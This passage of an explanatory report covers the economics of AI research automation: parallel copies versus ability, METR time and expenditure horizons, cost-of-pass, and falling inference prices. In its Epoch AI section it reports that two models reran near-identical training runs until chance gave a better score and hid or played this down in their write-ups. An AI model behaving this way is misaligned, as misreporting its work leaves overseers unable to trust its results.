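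Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why voting stops improving accuracy. With more attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and a scattering of other answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among thousands of attempts is almost always wrong. They conclude that a vote has usually settled within a few dozen attempts, after which running more copies raises the cost without changing the answer.

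So the number of copies needed to make up for less ability depends heavily on the checker. Extra copies help most with work such as formal proofs, where a computer can confirm every step. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the software faults they studied, the tests could give different verdicts on the same repair. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also allows for the possibility that a flawed checker may repeat its mistake when someone runs it again.

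More attempts also don't help if the model has no realistic chance of success. In tests by Brown and colleagues, one family of small models solved no programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Some impressive recent results used both many copies and a better model, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents showed in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The agents worked for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, but OpenAI also used an advanced model that was not available to the public, and a weaker model might have failed with any number of copies.

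### Why copies share blind spots

A hundred people who each solve 10% of problems may be much more useful than a hundred copies of a model that also solves 10%. If the people have different training, a different ten of them might solve each problem, so the group could solve them all. If the model always solves the same 10% of problems, a hundred copies still solve only 10%.

Copies run from the same file, so every copy has the same gaps and false beliefs left by training, even though chance affects which words each one writes and copies diverge as they read different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length account of deep learning, warns that the formula for repeated attempts relies almost entirely on the attempts being independent and the selection being perfect.

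Using several different models has limited benefit because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If all forecasters are equally accurate, averaging three of them cuts the variance of the error by 53% when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.77.

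Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

Giving copies different information and different jobs can recover some of the missing variety. In the Bun project, two copies reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers caught serious memory errors that the copy writing the code had missed. Still, 19 known faults got through both the reviewers and the tests, mostly where code that looked the same in both languages behaved differently.

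### Proposed exchange rates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is one of several forecasters who have roughly estimated these trade-offs. He estimates that a million-fold gain in effective compute might allow developers to run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms.

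The number of human-equivalent hours would then rise 4,000-fold. If the gain can be divided between more hours and greater ability, the remaining factor of 250 goes to ability. But the estimate gives only one combination, so we can't use it to work out how many extra copies a developer would have to give up for a given improvement in ability.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI might automate AI research, includes a rate for converting between programmers' speed and their number. In a note on the model, one of the forecasters writes that the speedup of each programmer is "basically the square root" of the equivalent increase in their number. A hundred times as many programmers are then worth a tenfold speedup, which is the same as a λ of 0.5. By this rule, speed contributes far more than number to AI 2027's "superhuman coder", which is defined by a 30-fold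 increase in both.

The AI Futures Project, however, does not think ability should be measured in the same unit. It objects to a model by the researchers Davidson and Houlden that converts all improvements into extra parallel workers, and calls this "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.

The objection is strongest where experiments are scarce. In the AI Futures Model, the supply of computation for experiments eventually limits progress, so further gains in coding matter less. A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. Suppose the five hours of waiting in the earlier example came from five one-hour experiments run in a row. A researcher whose taste let them skip three of those experiments would save three hours. Extra copies with ordinary taste could match that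 only if some of the experiments could run at the same time and there was enough equipment to run them.

### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that have the same total amount of computation but differ in how much time and how many staff they have to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
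|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to current leading companies | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match the progress of SlowCorp, which has less time and fewer, less able researchers. If losing time, staff and quality slows research tenfold, they argue, gaining them should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

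This is a steep discount, since AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff and 50 times the working time, or 2,500 times as many hours of work, and the staff are better too. Part of the discount is for the number of workers. Greenblatt and Lifland effectively use a λ of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, so each step gives about a threefold speedup. Multiplying the second step's threefold speedup by the 50-fold speed still gives about 150, so most of the remaining gap down to 20 presumably comes from the fixed supply of computation.

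The 50-fold speed also includes a factor of three because AIs work around the clock, so each copy does at most about 17 hours of work per clock hour while it is running. That is still well above the 0.5 to 5 hours that current token speeds suggest for Claude Opus 5 in fast mode.

Readers challenged the comparison in comments on a repost of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and would struggle partly because today's methods suit a very different ratio. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed methods suited to them, such as more automated experiments. This weakens the argument, because some of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from the sudden change. Without that effect, the expected gain for AutomatedCorp would be smaller.

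Another reader suspected that 1,000 research groups of AIs might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even with a λ as low as 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold speedup, in addition to the 50-fold gain in speed. But the thought experiment assumes that the AIs have overcome any lack of variety in their ideas. If they haven't, the evidence on shared errors suggests that λ could be lower for copies than for people.

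Another disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. If only experiments near the largest scale are informative, the supply of chips limits how many AutomatedCorp can run, and extra thought helps only in choosing which to run. Greenblatt answers that the company could aim to build a smaller model and run many experiments close to that size, although it would then lose some of the benefit of its chips.

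Research outside computing faces physical limits as well. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that research and development may need technical equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. A crop trial takes a growing season however many copies work on it. Faster copies could plan the trial and analyze the data in minutes, but they couldn't shorten the season. More copies could design many trials to run in the same season, though each trial would need its own land.

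## Comparing AI with humans when results depend on spending

Running more copies of an AI, or letting one copy think for longer, costs money and often improves the result. People also tend to do better work when paid for more time. On many tasks, then, whether an AI is as good as a human depends on how much is spent on each. An AI may beat a person when each has $100 to spend and lose when each has $10,000.

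In July 2026, METR published a taxonomy of measures for comparing AI with humans when results depend on spending. The measures are based on score curves. The AI's curve, s_A(x), gives the score the AI reaches by spending x, and the human curve, s_H(x), does the same for people. (The *s* here stands for score, not thinking speed.) The score can be any measure of success, such as how much faster a program runs after someone has worked on it. Spending can be measured in time, tokens or money. Money is usually the most useful for this comparison because the total can include the cost of experiments as well as wages and inference.

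If human and AI scores both level off at low spending, the budget hardly matters. Someone who knows the capital of Peru can name it in a second, and another hour won't improve the answer. The comparison is harder when scores keep rising with spending. According to METR, on most tasks in mid-2026, AI agents improved quickly at first as spending rose and then slowed down, while people improved more slowly at first but kept improving. In that case, the AI gives the better result only for budgets below the point where the two curves cross.

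Measuring the curves is difficult, partly because people and agents plan around their budgets. Someone with a week for a project may spend the first day reading, and so have less done by the end of that day than someone who has only one day. METR therefore recommends telling both the people and the agents in advance how much they can spend and how they will be scored.

### What a time horizon measures

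METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, leaves most of this out. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task from its length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

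The horizon measures difficulty in hours of human work, not the AI's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI has an even chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

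Each task is also a single piece of work that is hard to split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI can't get a longer horizon by running more copies on separate problems. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so an experienced employee who knows the project would often need less time.

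A time horizon doesn't show how much the AI spent. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours, which costs $4,050 at $150 an hour. An AI that completes it for $40 and one that needs $40,000 both count as successful. METR acknowledged in another July 2026 study that the method doesn't fully specify a budget for tokens, experiments or calendar time. This mattered little while extra spending stopped improving models' results at a small fraction of what a person costs, because METR could give them enough tokens to reach that point. It matters much more if a model is still improving when it has cost as much as a person.

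A spending limit can determine whether a time horizon can be calculated. METR cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

The limit also affects comparisons between models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied how scores rise with inference compute across several generations of models. It found that newer models did better mainly because they could solve more tasks and solve them more reliably, and less because they used compute more efficiently. A test with a small budget may therefore miss much of what a new model can do, because some of the tasks that only newer models can solve take a lot of compute.

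The human times are uncertain as well. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 task set, and used estimates for the rest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as individual people differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

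Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

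### Measures that take spending into account

The alternatives in METR's taxonomy are easiest to compare with an example. Suppose an agent and a team of people each try to make a program faster. The agent improves the program's speed steadily until the total gain reaches 1% after $500 of spending, then makes no further progress. The people keep gaining 1% for every $2,500 spent.

With $500, the agent gains 1% and the people only 0.2%, so the agent looks five times as good. With $2,500, they are equal. With $10,000, the people gain 4% and look four times as good as the agent. A benchmark that fixes the budget in advance, as most do, would report only one of these results. (Some proposed definitions of AGI do the same by setting a time limit.)

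For the other measures, let x_A(y) be the minimum the agent must spend to reach a score of y, and let x_H(y) be the minimum people must spend to reach the same score.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s_A(x) | 1% for any budget of $500 or more |
| Spending at fixed score | x_A(y) | $500 for a 1% gain; no amount is enough for 2% |
| Human-equivalent spending | x_H(s_A(x)) | $2,500 for any budget of $500 or more |
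| Human-relative cost | x_H(y) ÷ x_A(y) | 5 for any gain up to 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $2,500 |
| Cost saving | the largest value of x_H(s_A(x)) − x | $2,000 |

Human-equivalent spending is the amount it would cost to get the agent's result from people. It resembles a time horizon, but uses the agent's exact score, not just whether it passed. Human-relative cost is human-equivalent spending divided by the amount spent on the agent, so higher numbers favor the agent.

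The expenditure horizon is the spending level at which the curves cross. The cost saving is the most that anyone can save by using the agent instead of people. Here the agent does for $500 what would otherwise cost $2,500, so the cost saving is $2,000.

These measures respond differently to progress. If the agent's price halves, so that it reaches the same 1% for $250, the human-relative cost doubles to 10 and the cost saving rises to $2,250, but the expenditure horizon stays at $2,500. If the agent instead keeps its old price but doesn't stall until 2%, the horizon doubles to $5,000 while the human-relative cost stays at 5. So the expenditure horizon mostly reflects how far an agent can get, and is a poor guide to how cheaply it gets there.

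Comparing the agent alone with people alone also leaves out the option of using both. With $3,000, the agent alone gains 1% and people alone gain 1.2%. A manager who spent the first $500 on the agent and the remaining $2,500 on people could gain about 2% in total, assuming the agent hadn't already made the improvements that people would have found most easily.

The manager could not gain 6% just by running the agent six times. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can reach only the low apples. Once one run has picked them, few are left for the next, however much fruit remains higher up. This is the problem of shared blind spots again, and spending more on the same agent can't fix it.

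The best choice also depends on what the result is worth. If a 1% gain is worth $1,000 to the buyer, it makes sense to pay $500 for the agent but not $2,500 for the people, even though the people would outperform the agent on any large budget. If a 1% gain is worth $5,000, it makes sense to use both.

### The cost of a correct answer

For tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. This is the expected cost per task given earlier, where an attempt costs *h* × *c* ÷ *s*. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is $8.

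Erol and colleagues make the calculation separately for each problem and then choose the cheapest model or qualified person. Suppose an expert charges $50 per problem and always succeeds. On the first problem, the AI's cost-of-pass is $8, so the AI should do it. On a second problem, each $2 attempt by the AI succeeds only one time in a thousand, so its cost-of-pass is $2,000 and the expert should do it. The two correct answers cost $58 in total.

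Averaging the AI's chances of success on the two problems first would be misleading. The average is about 12.6%, which implies that a correct answer costs about $16 and that the AI should do both problems. The results for GPT-5 suggest that real tasks can be this uneven.

Cost-of-pass also leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. If an expert charges $10 to check each attempt, the first problem costs $12 ÷ 0.25, or $48, which is almost as much as hiring the expert to solve it. The cost comparisons in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test based on professional work, include the time an expert spends reviewing the AI's work and redoing it when it isn't good enough.

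### Early evidence that the curves cross

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared AI agents with people at several budgets. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts.

With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

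The models in that test are long out of date, but the pattern has shaped how researchers compare AI with humans. RE-Bench gave agents and experts equal time rather than equal budgets. An hour of an agent's work probably cost less than an hour of an expert's, so at equal cost the agents might have stayed ahead for longer.

### The NanoGPT study

In its July 2026 study, which introduced the expenditure horizon, METR estimated the dollar amount at which the curves cross. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants build on each other's programs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

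To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, the result was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost of a further 1% hardly changed even as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

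METR then had six models try to improve on the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. In each run, the agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many small changes will find some that only look faster. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, no improvement remained, and their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of labor into the contest, so horizons of a few thousand dollars are modest.

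The exact figures depend heavily on the human curve. METR recalculated them for cheaper and more expensive human labor.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost between the first row and the last changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The order of the two models is also reversed in the first row. The $14,400 is more than METR planned to spend on any run, so that figure seems to depend on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress.

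METR thinks the $2,500 human cost is probably too low. One contestant reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion across 18 records, or about 28 hours per record, compared with roughly 23 hours of direct work per record in the interviews. If that much background time was typical, counting it would more than double the human cost and raise the horizons considerably.

The comparison is also uneven because the agents' costs include chips and the human costs don't, but this probably matters less. Each of the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, which would add perhaps $200 to the cost of each 1%. The agents spent far more, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR considers its setup inefficient but doubts that a cheaper one would change the horizons much. As in the earlier example, an agent that stalls at the same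 score has the same horizon however cheaply it gets there.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target, which might not work reliably in another run. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but praised a few ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. If only the acceptable changes count, Opus 4.8's horizon is at most about $2,250 and GPT-5.5's about $1,250.

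The results also may not carry over to other problems. An AI had already produced at least one of the earlier records, so some of the gains that agents find easily had already been made before the test began. The agents' developers may also have trained them on this contest. METR tested agents working alone, but a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

### A test against a published discovery

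AI research involves more than speeding up existing programs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models could invent a new training method. The researchers chose a recent paper that the models had never seen. Its method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, and asked them to improve on the same starting point as the paper.

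Fable 5's method didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Sol's method also made training much slower, so that figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of training time. The result therefore depends heavily on which resource the comparison holds equal.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid this or played it down. As in the NanoGPT study, someone had to check the work before the scores could be trusted, and the cost of using AI should include that labor.

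Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper during training. This suggests that they had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test scores AI at only one budget, so it can't show the budget at which AI and humans would do equally well. Owen and Bye don't estimate how much the original research cost. The original paper also reports a successful project, and many human research projects fail, so an average team with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched it either. The test does show that these models did not come close to a good recent human result, even with thousands of dollars of experiments.

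### Whether the curves still cross

METR's newest results are more favorable to AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

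This means that on such tasks, people no longer overtake AI within the budgets that METR usually tests, though they may still do so with larger ones. If an AI matches someone who cost $4,000, and costs no more itself, its expenditure horizon is at least $4,000. Testing whether the person would pull ahead with $40,000 would be expensive, because someone would have to pay skilled people to work on the same problem for months.

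People are still ahead on work that depends more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work from the November report. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. On work like this, AI may be behind at every budget, or ahead only at budgets too small to produce anything useful.

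Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap could come from the projections, which extend METR's results to models using another index. But the gap is large enough to suggest that benchmark tasks are much easier for AI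 than the work these companies do.

On well-defined technical tasks that a computer can check, the point where humans overtake AI seems to have moved to much larger budgets or disappeared. On open-ended work, people with enough time still produce results that AI doesn't.

### When AI wins at every budget

Several of these measures stop working once AI is ahead everywhere. Suppose the agent in the earlier example no longer stalls and gains 1% for every $500 without limit, while people still need $2,500 for each 1%. The curves never cross, so the expenditure horizon is infinite. The cost saving is four times what the agent spends, so it has no maximum. Time horizons fail for a similar reason. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task METR has, METR can't find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Before the November update, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable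 with the tasks it had.

The human-relative cost is still 5, and METR notes that this measure remains useful in such cases. It works only for scores that people can reach at some price. For higher scores, researchers can still compare AIs with each other, either by their scores for the same money or by the cost of reaching the same score.

Researchers can also measure how much human time an AI saves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked for up to eight hours with an AI to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a small trial of the method, and it counted only the hours that people actively worked, so the speedup doesn't account for differences in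 what the AIs cost to run.

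## Whether human-level AI work is getting cheaper than human work

The price of a fixed level of AI performance falls quickly, so a result that was expensive last year is usually affordable now. But the price of the best performance available has risen, because the strongest models tend to be larger and run for longer.

Neither trend shows whether AI is getting cheaper than people. If a new model costs ten times as much per task as the last one, but does tasks that take a person ten times as long, its cost per hour of human work replaced is unchanged.

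### The falling price of a fixed result

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model needed for a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They estimated how fast the resulting cost fell for a given score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

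| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (practice versions of a mathematics contest) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall in prices at all. Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price of scoring in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

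Part of the fall in prices comes from competition, which can't push them below cost for long. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so providers can't add much markup. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score from these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms and training. That last figure has a wide interval, 1.5 to 6.8, but forecasters still use it, for example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

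Some better-known estimates show prices falling much faster. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of science questions, it was falling 40-fold a year. But those were prices per token, and many newer models write far more tokens per answer.

A result can also get cheaper while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of achieving a given result is falling very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year overall, in line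 with Gundlach and colleagues.

Token prices on their own have fallen more slowly. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or almost threefold a year. Within the cheapest class of models, the price per token took 1.1 years to halve. Models in that class also improved over time, which the price per token doesn't show.

Better software is still increasing the amount of work AI agents can do on each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity can therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

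If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, even an extremely expensive human-level system could become affordable fairly soon. The imaginary System A costs $10 billion a year, or about $1.14 million for each hour of human-equivalent work. To match a wage of $50 an hour, its price would have to fall by a factor of about 23,000, which would take a little over four years at the faster rate and just over six at the slower one.

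This is a long extrapolation from less than two years of data. Epoch AI thinks the fall could slow, because below some size a model may be too small to have strong general skills. Much of the recent saving comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

### The rising price of the best result

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running whichever model had the best score on the same three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This is compatible with the falling prices above. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

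Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running each benchmark constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did without that limit. Scores on the mathematics and software benchmarks still improved more than 80% as fast.

Unlike these benchmarks, METR's data include what a person would charge for the same work, so researchers have used the data to study whether the best AI is getting more expensive relative to human labor.

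### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* starts from METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Ord defines a model's "hourly cost" as the cost of using it on a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If a model has a two-hour horizon and costs $20 to use on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

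To estimate hourly costs, Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as spending per task rises. The models' curves level off, while the human line is almost straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot". Before that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less than 10%. At the "saturation point", spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly marks where the plateau begins.

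A human software engineer costs $120 an hour in this data. The models' lowest hourly costs range from $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (o3), but they cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 24 times as much.

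Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, the newest models would be too expensive to use for the longest tasks they can do, and practical uses of AI would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord also warned that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to be estimates based on o1, an older and expensive model, and might be several times too high. The costs of these models came closest to human wages or exceeded them. Some models also did not submit answers until the budget had almost run out, which distorts the ends of their curves. Ord had only a few models to compare and did not calculate a trend over time.

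Epoch AI objected that Ord's figures are for models that were the best available when they came out, so they leave out how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. If costs fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, $350 an hour would drop below $120 in about six to eight months. On this view, high hourly costs would delay the use of new abilities by months, unless each new generation starts at a cost further above human wages than the last.

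### Why a later analysis found no rise

In 2026, a critic of Ord's analysis used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. The critic estimated each run's cost from its tokens and divided it by the human cost of the same task. The main comparison used each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its time horizon. The median ratio was around 3% for recent leading models and had not risen from one generation to the next.

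The critic then tested what happens when a company refuses to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. For each model, the critic found the longest task it had at least an even chance of completing within the limit. Without a limit, this length doubled about every three months. A limit of 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour, ruled out some models and shortened the tasks others could complete, but the length still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months.

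The analyses differ mainly because Ord's dollar figures are spending limits, while the critic's are estimates of what models spent. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches when every task has the same maximum budget. Success on a few very long tasks can raise that horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for them, even if the model spends much less on most other tasks.

Suppose a model completes two-hour tasks for $2 each and some eight-hour tasks for $40 each. If its horizon reaches two hours only when the eight-hour successes are counted, the budget has to be $40 per task. Ord's method then divides $40 by the two-hour horizon to get an hourly cost of $20. But the model costs $1 per hour of human work on the two-hour tasks and $5 on the eight-hour ones.

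Similarly, GPT-5 completed one-to-two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29 in the critic's data, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models the critic checked, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median that models spent. Because the error varies so much between models, it could create a false trend or hide a real one.

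The two analyses also treat failures differently. In the chart Ord used, a run that hasn't finished when its budget runs out counts as a failure, which shortens the horizon for that budget. The critic's main result leaves out failed runs, which makes AI look cheaper because models may succeed mostly on tasks that need few tokens. When the critic included failures, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, but changed little for most other models.

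Spending past the plateau complicates both Ord's analysis and the critic's. METR often let models run long after they had stopped improving, and how long varied by model, so Ord had to estimate where each plateau began instead of using the total spent. The critic counted all the tokens in each successful run, including any the model didn't need, which probably makes the ratios too high.

The critic's data also didn't separate input tokens from output tokens, which have different prices, and METR ran different models with different supporting software. These problems make the 3% figure uncertain, but they could hide a large upward trend only if they grew steadily worse or better over time.

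The data therefore support the critic's conclusion that, up to early 2026, AI was not getting more expensive relative to people on METR's tasks. Ord is still right that getting the last bit of performance out of a model can be very expensive. This may matter more for the newest models, some of which keep improving at budgets where older ones had stopped improving.

### The cost of checking and redoing AI work

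At a cost ratio of 3%, a company would save less than 97%, because half of a model's attempts fail on tasks at its time horizon. If a person has to redo the failed tasks, the average cost is 3% for the AI plus 50% for the person, or 53% of the human cost. That assumes failed attempts cost no more than successful ones, and that spotting the failures costs nothing, as with METR's automatic scoring.

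*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated these costs for 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 at typical wages. Checking an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

They considered an expert who lets a model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. If *a* is the cost of running the AI, *r* the cost of the review, *H* the human cost and *w* the share of tasks on which the AI's work is good enough, the expected cost is

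*a* + *r* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

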